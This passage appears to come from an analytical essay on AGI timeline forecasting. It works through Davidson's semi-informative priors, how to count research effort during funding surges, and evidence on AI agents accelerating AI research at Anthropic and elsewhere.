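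He prefers to define a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far. A field that has done 10,000 researcher-years of work completes a trial with the next 100, and a field that has done a million needs another 10,000. This definition suits someone who doesn't know whether AGI will take thousands of researcher-years or hundreds of millions.

He derives this unit from an equation for technological progress that Jones introduced in 1995:

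Ȧ = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers at the time, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later work. If φ is above 0, past discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is below 0, good ideas become harder to find.

Davidson assumes φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, yet technology grew at a roughly constant rate.

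Dividing both sides of the equation by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) × δ × R

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. A is therefore proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). If φ is 0.5, A is proportional to R squared, and 1 percent more total research raises the level of technology by 2.01 percent. The increase is the same whether total research goes from 100 researcher-years to 101 or from 100,000 to 101,000.

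To link technology to AGI, Davidson also assumes that each 1 percent improvement in A has the same chance of producing AGI. He acknowledges that this assumption isn't trivial. A forecaster could instead assign the same chance to each equal absolute increase in A, which would make each further 1 percent more likely to produce AGI than the last. Davidson prefers percentages because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1 percent.

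### From 4 percent to 8 percent

If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, the number of trials per year is also constant, and faster growth produces more trials per year. Davidson sets the chance of success per trial so that a research field growing at a typical rate gets the same forecast as it would from calendar years. For the typical rate, he uses 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014.

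For AI he assumes growth of 11 percent a year. The number of 1 percent increases in a year is proportional to the logarithm of growth, so AI completes

ln 1.11 ÷ ln 1.043 = 2.5

times as many trials a year as a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40:

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

AI has two and a half times as many trials but only about twice the probability, because past failures increase along with future attempts.

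Both growth rates are uncertain. The 11 percent comes from the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, because Davidson found no direct figures for the growth of the AI workforce. That number can also rise because each author writes more papers or journals publish more. Other indicators gave growth rates from 3 to 21 percent, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 3.2 and 11 percent. The typical rate of 4.3 percent may be too low, since small fields probably grow faster than research as a whole. Doubling it to 8.6 percent reduces the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 5.1 percent.

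Davidson also counted increases in the computing power used to train AI systems, which gave a central estimate of 15 percent. His overall estimate, which combines the different units and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was again about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. These forecasts use data up to 2020. In the discussion of the shorter version, he said that his estimate for 2036 would fall to about 4 percent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028.

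### When crowding matters

Jones's equation in this form assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists replace L with L^λ to allow for duplication and crowding. The parallelisation exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if there is no duplication or crowding and lower if there is. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

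Davidson, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), writes in a note to the edition on its website that this change wouldn't affect his results. He is right for a field that grows steadily. If L grows by 11 percent a year and λ is 0.5, both L^λ and its cumulative total grow by about 5.5 percent a year. In a typical field, that total grows by about 2.15 percent a year instead of 4.3. The number of trials halves in both, so AI still completes about two and a half times as many as a typical field. Davidson's method offsets the halving by giving each trial about twice the chance of success.

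The cancellation requires AI research to suffer from crowding to the same degree as a typical field. It also requires steady growth, which a surge interrupts. Write E for cumulative effective effort, the running total of L^λ. At any moment, E grows at the rate

L^λ ÷ E

On the day the number of researchers doubles, E is the same as the day before, so the trial rate rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1 and 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The typical field used to set the chance per trial had no such jump, so the difference between these factors doesn't cancel out.

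Davidson explains in his notes why cumulative effort responds slowly to a change in workforce growth. If the growth rate of the workforce suddenly rises from 11 to 16 percent, total researcher-years keep growing at about 11 percent at first, because most of the total comes from earlier years. By the equation above, with λ at 1, they will be growing at only about 13 percent five years later. He used this to show that uneven growth in the past makes little difference to his forecast for 2036. Over a shorter period, the delay has a large effect on the result.

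Davidson acknowledges that his preferred unit "omits the benefits of spreading out research over serial time". In that unit, 1,000 researchers working for ten years equal 10,000 working for one. But with a λ of 0.5, the smaller group accumulates 10 × 1,000^0.5, or 316 units of effective effort, while the larger group accumulates 100. The unit therefore overstates the effective effort from any sudden burst of research.

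### A five-year surge, counted five ways

Suppose a research field has long been growing at a continuous rate of 4 percent a year. A funder then keeps the field's budget at twice its normal level, after inflation, for five years. Forecasters who use different units will disagree about how many extra trials this buys.

In a field growing steadily at 4 percent, all past research adds up to 25 times the current year's work. If that total is 100 units, five more years of normal growth will add 22.14 units. A forecaster who assumes that twice the money means twice the researchers will add 44.28 units instead. The number of percentage increases is proportional to the logarithm of the total, so the surge multiplies the number of trials by

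ln(144.28 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(122.14 ÷ 100) = 1.83

The ratio is below 2 because the extra research raises the total, so each later 1 percent takes more work.

Now suppose the number of researchers really does double but λ is 0.5. Effective effort then grows by only 2 percent a year in normal times, and the past total equals 50 years of current work. Five normal years add 10.52 units to every 100. Twice as many researchers do 1.41 times as much effective work, so the surge years add 14.87:

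ln 1.1487 ÷ ln 1.1052 = 1.39

The number of researchers may also respond weakly to money. With an elasticity of headcount to real dollars of 0.3, roughly what the NIH figures for postdocs and senior faculty imply, doubling the budget multiplies the workforce by 2^0.3, or 1.23. Without crowding, the surge years then add 1.23 times 22.14, or 27.26 units:

ln 1.2726 ÷ ln 1.2214 = 1.21

If both corrections apply, the surge multiplies effective work by 1.23^0.5, or 1.11, and the ratio is

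ln 1.1167 ÷ ln 1.1052 = 1.10

Someone who counts calendar years will say that five years are five years, and the ratio is 1.

The last column of the table applies Davidson's central guess to these ratios, assuming that the field had already failed for 64 years and that the typical growth rate is 4 percent.

| How the forecaster counts | Researchers, relative to normal | λ | Trials, relative to no surge | Chance of success in the five years |
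|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled money as doubled researchers | 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 2.5% |
| Doubled researchers, with crowding | 2 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.9% |
| Actual researchers, if headcount follows money at 0.3 | 1.23 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.6% |
| Actual researchers, with crowding | 1.23 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.5% |
| Calendar years | | | 1.00 | 1.4% |

Evidence supports the headcount elasticity of 0.3, but the λ of 0.5 is only an illustration. The example also assumes that the surge starts at full size. If the budget rose gradually to twice its normal level over the five years, which is closer to what happened at NIH, the ratio would be 1.40 for someone who counts money as researchers and 1.05 with both corrections.

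### Errors from counting money and errors from counting people

If both corrections are right, treating a doubled budget as a doubled number of researchers overstates the number of trials by 66 percent, while counting the researchers actually hired overstates it by only 9 percent. For a surge like the NIH doubling, most of the improvement therefore comes from replacing budget figures with employment records. Even counting calendar years, which ignores the surge, comes closer to the corrected figure than using the budget does.

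Money is a poor proxy for research effort because, as the NIH doubling showed, it can pay for many things besides additional researchers. Forecasters can avoid this problem by counting researchers directly.

That forecaster still has to account for crowding, which gets worse as more people join. In the example, crowding has little effect when the workforce is 23 percent larger than normal. If the workforce actually doubles, a plain count of researcher-years gives 1.83, which overstates the effective figure of 1.39 by 32 percent.

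The NIH evidence is much less informative about λ than about headcount. Hur and colleagues found no significant fall in papers per postdoc during the doubling, and Park and colleagues found that projects funded only because of the 2009 stimulus were somewhat less productive per dollar than regular ones. Both results suggest that crowding was milder than a λ of 0.5 implies. But two laboratories competing for the same result may each publish a paper, so paper counts can miss the duplication that λ is meant to measure. With a λ of 0.8, the fully corrected ratio in the example rises from 1.10 to 1.17.

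The headcount elasticity is also uncertain, and changing it affects the result more. NIH did not pay for every postdoc in the figures, and the number of graduate students responded more strongly to funding. An elasticity of 0.6 would raise the ratio without crowding from 1.21 to 1.45, which is still well below 1.83.

Researcher-years can also understate a surge because they leave out improvements in equipment. Using them also requires deciding how to count AI agents that do research.

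### Why a longer surge should count for more

Supporters of measuring effort in money or researcher-years can reply that the losses in the example are temporary, because universities eventually train more people and beginners gain experience.

Inexperience alone can noticeably reduce the output of a short surge. Suppose the workforce doubles on the first day and each extra researcher does half as much as an experienced one for the first two years. Without crowding, the surge then produces 1.69 times the normal number of trials over five years, compared with 1.83 times if everyone is fully trained from the start. If the field stays at twice its normal size for twenty years, the ratios are 1.53 and 1.55, so the two slow years make little difference.

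The supply of people has a larger effect. Suppose the elasticity of headcount with respect to funding is 0.3 for the first five years and 0.9 after that, with no crowding. A five-year surge then adds about one year's worth of normal progress, compared with 4.2 if the number of researchers had doubled. A twenty-year surge adds 8.7 years' worth, compared with 11. A forecaster who assumes that headcount grows in proportion to funding therefore overstates the gain fourfold for the five-year surge, but only by about a quarter for the twenty-year one.

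Crowding is different, because larger teams may keep duplicating each other's work however well trained they are. But Davidson's cancellation gradually applies again if the surge lasts long enough. A field growing at 4 percent a year normally doubles in about 17 years, so a field that has permanently doubled has the workforce it would otherwise have had 17 years later. Its progress will eventually be about 17 years ahead too, whatever the value of λ.

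A low λ delays the gain. After five years, the doubled field is 4.2 years ahead if λ is 1 and 1.9 if λ is 0.5. After fifty years, it is 15.6 years ahead if λ is 1 and 11.6 if λ is 0.5. Davidson's claim that λ makes no difference is therefore a good approximation for a field that has grown steadily for many decades, but not for one that has doubled in the past few years.

The reply is persuasive if the money lasts, though it is based on how long training takes rather than on a measured long-run elasticity. A forecaster who assumes a surge will reach its long-run effect is also predicting that funders will keep paying for it. NIH's budget stopped growing before most students who entered during the boom could finish their training. Only those who found research posts added to later researcher-years, and counting all of their contribution in the year NIH paid for their training would date it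 too early.

### Whether research is a series of trials

Some critics reject an earlier step in the framework, the assumption that each attempt has the same chance of success. They argue that the first attempts at an invention usually have no chance because the necessary knowledge and materials don't exist yet, and that success quickly becomes almost certain once they do. Inventors in ancient Greece could have failed to make an electric light bulb for centuries without learning anything about the chances of an inventor in the 1870s. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of Davidson's report by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, calls the assumption of a constant chance somewhat dubious.

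Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament partly supports treating research as repeated trials with a constant chance of success. His laboratory tested thousands of plant materials with little idea which would work, so each test was much like such a trial. But Edison could begin that search only after others had spent most of a century working on electricity and earlier lamps, so repeated trials describe the last stage of the invention better than the whole of it.

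Davidson accepts that AGI probably has to be built in stages. He suggests starting the count later, perhaps in 1966, though he admits that the true chance of success would rise gradually instead of jumping from zero in that year. He also built a version of the model in which researchers have to solve several separate problems before they can build AGI. This version gives a much lower chance of success in the first few decades, but after 20 to 50 years of research its estimates are within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

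This agreement depends on not knowing how many of the problems remain. Davidson calculates what happens when the forecaster does know, giving each problem Laplace's even chance of being solved in its first trial. If one problem is still unsolved after 64 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent. If three independent problems are unsolved, the chance is 0.8 percent by 2036 and 22 percent by 2120, because there is more time to solve them all. A forecaster with good evidence about what is still missing should therefore rely on that evidence more than on a count of failures.

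Epoch AI lists among the framework's weaknesses that it ignores evidence about how close existing systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought the gap was a reason to lower his estimates of the chance of AGI in the next few years. If systems came close to AGI, the framework's estimates would be too low. The framework also ignores what a surge in researchers shows about the field, since people often join because the research is going well. Davidson mentions this as a drawback of every version that counts researchers. A surge caused by a political decision, like the NIH doubling, is much weaker evidence that research is going well.

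The objection weakens Davidson's probabilities more than it weakens the comparison of units. The ratios from 1.00 to 1.83 follow from Jones's equation and don't depend on the assumption that each 1 percent of progress has an equal chance of producing AGI. They measure how much further, in percentage terms, technology advances during the surge than it would have otherwise. A critic who rejects the repeated-trials assumption can still use them when asking how much sooner the prerequisites will be ready.

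The critic's picture does affect the choice of λ. A thousand people can test a thousand filaments at once, so λ is close to 1 in that kind of search until they run out of promising materials. If each discovery depends on the one before it, extra people help much less and λ is lower. The more AGI depends on a sequence of discoveries, the more a sudden increase in researcher-years will overstate the progress that follows.

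## How AI research differs from biomedical research in its response to money

The NIH elasticities come from a field that spends most of its money on people, while AI companies spend more on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models, compared with about three-quarters of research spending in general.

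The supply of people responds slowly to money, so a field that spends less of its budget on pay should have a higher short-run elasticity. With a labour supply elasticity of 0.5, headcount rises by 0.33 percent for each 1 percent of extra spending. If companies can also buy as much computing as they like at a constant price, the elasticity of all real inputs to dollars is

(1/3 × 0.33) + (2/3 × 1) = 0.78

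Doubling the budget would therefore buy 71 percent more inputs in AI, compared with 41 percent more in a field that spends three-quarters of its budget on pay.

It is harder to tell how much of a growing payroll goes to higher pay. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish their total research spending and to count researchers separately from engineers, because total staff numbers are a poor guide to either. In the figures they have collected, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, and revenue grew about threefold a year. If payroll kept pace with revenue, average pay rose by roughly 0 to 50 percent a year, and roughly 63 to 100 percent of the growth in payroll went to additional staff. Goolsbee's results for the defence build-up imply that the share was about 44 percent for physicists. But AI companies get most of their money from investors,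 so payroll may have grown faster than revenue, in which case a larger share of the growth went to higher pay.

As with NIH, staff numbers at a few employers exaggerate the field's growth, because some new hires were already doing AI research elsewhere.

Adjusting AI spending for inflation is difficult because no existing price index fits it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pay rises 10 percent in a year and the price of computing falls 30 percent. If computing makes up two-thirds of spending, the cost of last year's mix of inputs falls 17 percent, and an unchanged budget buys 20 percent more. Nominal dollars may therefore understate the growth in AI research inputs, whereas they overstated it for NIH.

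### When people and computing grow at different rates

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for trying out ideas and for models it did not release.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year, far faster than any field can train scientists. But shortages of electricity and land for data centres also limit computing, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

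AI research may slow down if staff and computing don't grow together. Researchers need computing to test ideas such as a better training method, so if a company doubles its staff without adding chips, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. The company may also run out of ideas worth testing if it doubles its chips without hiring.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (the Greek letter sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If L is the number of researchers and E is the amount of computing, both relative to their starting levels, and pay is a third of spending, then research effort is

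[⅓ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ⅔ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes L^⅓ × E^⅔. The table compares that case with a σ of 0.25, which makes the two inputs hard to substitute for each other. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates a σ of 0.25 for AI and human effort in software development. The value is only an illustration here, because an attempt to measure σ for researchers and computing was inconclusive.

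| Change | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | × 1.26 | × 1.12 |
| Twice the computing | × 1.59 | × 1.34 |
| Twice as much of both | × 2 | × 2 |
| 100 times the researchers | × 4.6 | × 1.14 |
| 100 times the computing | × 21.5 | × 1.44 |

The two columns are fairly close for small changes, but they differ by a factor of four for a hundredfold increase in researchers, which is the change that matters if software can do researchers' work. Past growth is little help in telling which column is closer to the truth, because staff and chips have grown at similar rates.

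### Training and experience

A biologist in the 1990s typically trained for a decade or more. AI companies have grown too quickly for most of their staff to have completed such training after the money arrived. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tripled in size in a year. At least two-thirds of its staff had therefore joined within that year, and most of the researchers among them must have learned their skills elsewhere.

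This suggests that people can move into AI research faster than into biomedical research, though it doesn't show how long a beginner needs to train. Many of the new staff may have first spent years in software or academic research, and a company can skip that training only as long as other employers and universities have provided it.

Anthropic has also grown differently from NIH-funded laboratories, which mostly added postdocs and students. The share of junior people among its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent between early 2025 and 2026. If technical hiring tripled along with the company, Anthropic hired about as many junior people as before, and the additional hires were all experienced. In an April survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

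In the short run, hiring experienced people avoids much of the loss that inexperience normally causes during a surge. In the long run it could create a shortage of senior researchers, because they start out as junior staff. That shortage would matter less if software also became able to do senior researchers' work.

### Software that does research

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work AI does with no human involved. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research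 and development was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic based the measure on internal records, including messages between staff, and had its own models do the rating. A model might misjudge how much another model contributed, and messages may not show how much checking people did, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact percentage.

The 26 percent is also not a gain in speed. If that part of the work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. In practice, supervision takes some time, which lowers the figure, and AI also speeds up much of the other work, which raises it.

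Demirer and colleagues measured what happens further along in software development. They used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, programmers made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. In logarithms, the ratio of releases to commits is

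ln 1.3 ÷ ln 2.8 = 0.25

This ratio resembles the low elasticities of papers to NIH money, but it measures how releases respond to commits, which are an intermediate product. The programmers did not receive 180 percent more money or hire more people to review their code. If the tools raised the cost of employing a programmer by 10 percent (an invented figure), the elasticity of releases to dollars would be ln 1.3 ÷ ln 1.1, or 2.8. The ratio also depends on which intermediate product is used. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, which would give 0.09. The ratio's match with the σ of 0.25 is a coincidence, since σ describes how well AI output can replace human effort at the next stage.

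Demirer and colleagues say the effect on releases was weak because people still have to review code and prepare it for publication. They also found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The study measures quality only indirectly and excludes software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code behind AI research.

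### What a researcher-year means

AI agents make it harder to count researcher-years. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic began working more hours than its employees in March 2026. By August, the agents employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the sixfold figure includes this waiting, agents were active for about 1.2 hours per hour of employee work.

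One year of an employee's work could therefore count as 1 researcher-year if a forecaster ignores agents, 2.2 if they add the agents' active time, or 7 if they add every agent hour. None of these measures effective effort well, because an agent can write in a minute what takes a person a day and still fail at a task the person finds easy. Agents running the same model may also try similar ideas, so they could duplicate more work than the same number of people would, which would make the parallelisation exponent λ lower for agents than for human researchers.

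Cunningham and colleagues suggest weighting each input by its share of research spending. A company that spends its money well buys each input until another dollar spent on it adds as much research as a dollar spent on anything else. The input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. If agents account for 10 percent of spending and a company uses ten times as many, research effort rises by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26. The method is reasonable for modest changes, but the shares themselves change when the use of agents grows quickly.

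Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 a year, enough to pay another employee in many fields.

Forecasters could instead measure what the work achieves. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. A 33-fold gain equals about 351 successive gains of 1 percent, so the whole improvement took roughly 5,600 hours, or a little under three researcher-years, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

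When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version, they made it only slightly faster. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4 percent. That comparison may be unfair to the models, because people had already made the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. If the analogy holds, agents' progress could surge and then fade once the easy gains are gone, even though the agents keep working.

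### Research that speeds up research

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same computing, and that model can help researchers find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

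(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and on that index the response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5. For the product of these two numbers and the gain in research productivity per index point to exceed 1, that gain must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

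They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point. Claude's score rose by 16 points after February 2025, and Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive:

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087

The loop's strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength may be lower still. They also think the loop's strength has been increasing.

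Even a loop that can't sustain itself raises the return on money. With a strength of 0.56, each 1 percent of extra research effort from outside the loop would eventually improve algorithms by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 2.3 percent, compared with 1 percent without the loop. A new leukaemia drug does much less to speed up the search for the next one. If the estimate is even roughly right, the long-run elasticity could be considerably higher in AI than in biomedicine.

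But the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If research effort still triples, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold drops to about 7 percent per point. Their estimate of 9 percent is above that threshold, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

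METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

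METR's result doesn't settle whether the loop is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power. METR relied on tests of tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to know by how much.

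### Do the bottlenecks disappear or move?

Some writers expect AI to avoid the limits that held back biomedical research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as agents take over research and engineering. A company can start another copy of a trained model as soon as it has the computing power, without waiting for a student to finish a doctorate. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues from METR's report that there is no clear obstacle, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

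Others think the bottleneck only moves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. The long waits between agents' actions fit this account. If software also takes over reviewing, research could still run short of computing for experiments, especially since the agents use chips too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

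The gap between what individuals report and what the company achieves also suggests that bottlenecks remain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra pace that METR found, it made the company's progress 1.8 times as fast:

ln 1.8 ÷ ln 12 = 0.24

METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so the exact number means little. Still, a doubling of the pace within a year is a far larger change than the NIH doubling produced in the number of papers. Research can accelerate even when bottlenecks cancel most of the gain in individual tasks.

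### When the money stops

NIH depends on yearly appropriations, while AI companies depend on customers and investors. Cunningham and colleagues report that money raised on investors' expectations covers more of the companies' spending than current revenue does. A surge in AI spending can continue in a way that NIH's could not, because a better model can bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing and another model. NIH earns almost nothing from the drugs its research makes possible.

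The same arrangement can make a stop in funding more abrupt. Suppose a company spends 100 a year, with 30 from customers and 70 from investors. If the investors withdraw after revenue has tripled to 90, the company has to cut spending by 10 percent. If revenue has only reached 45, it has to cut by 55 percent. Long-term computing contracts make the cut to other spending deeper, much as instalments on old grants did at NIH. If those contracts cost 40 a year, the company in the second case has 5 left for everything else, down from 60.

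Growth could also stop while money is still available. Anthropic's chief executive has called for leading AI companies to slow down together. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

The aftermath would probably differ from the hard landing at NIH, when most scientists stayed and competed for grants. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company can switch off agents without putting anyone out of work. Its employees, however, could struggle to find new jobs, particularly if several AI companies lost their investors at once and nobody else was hiring.
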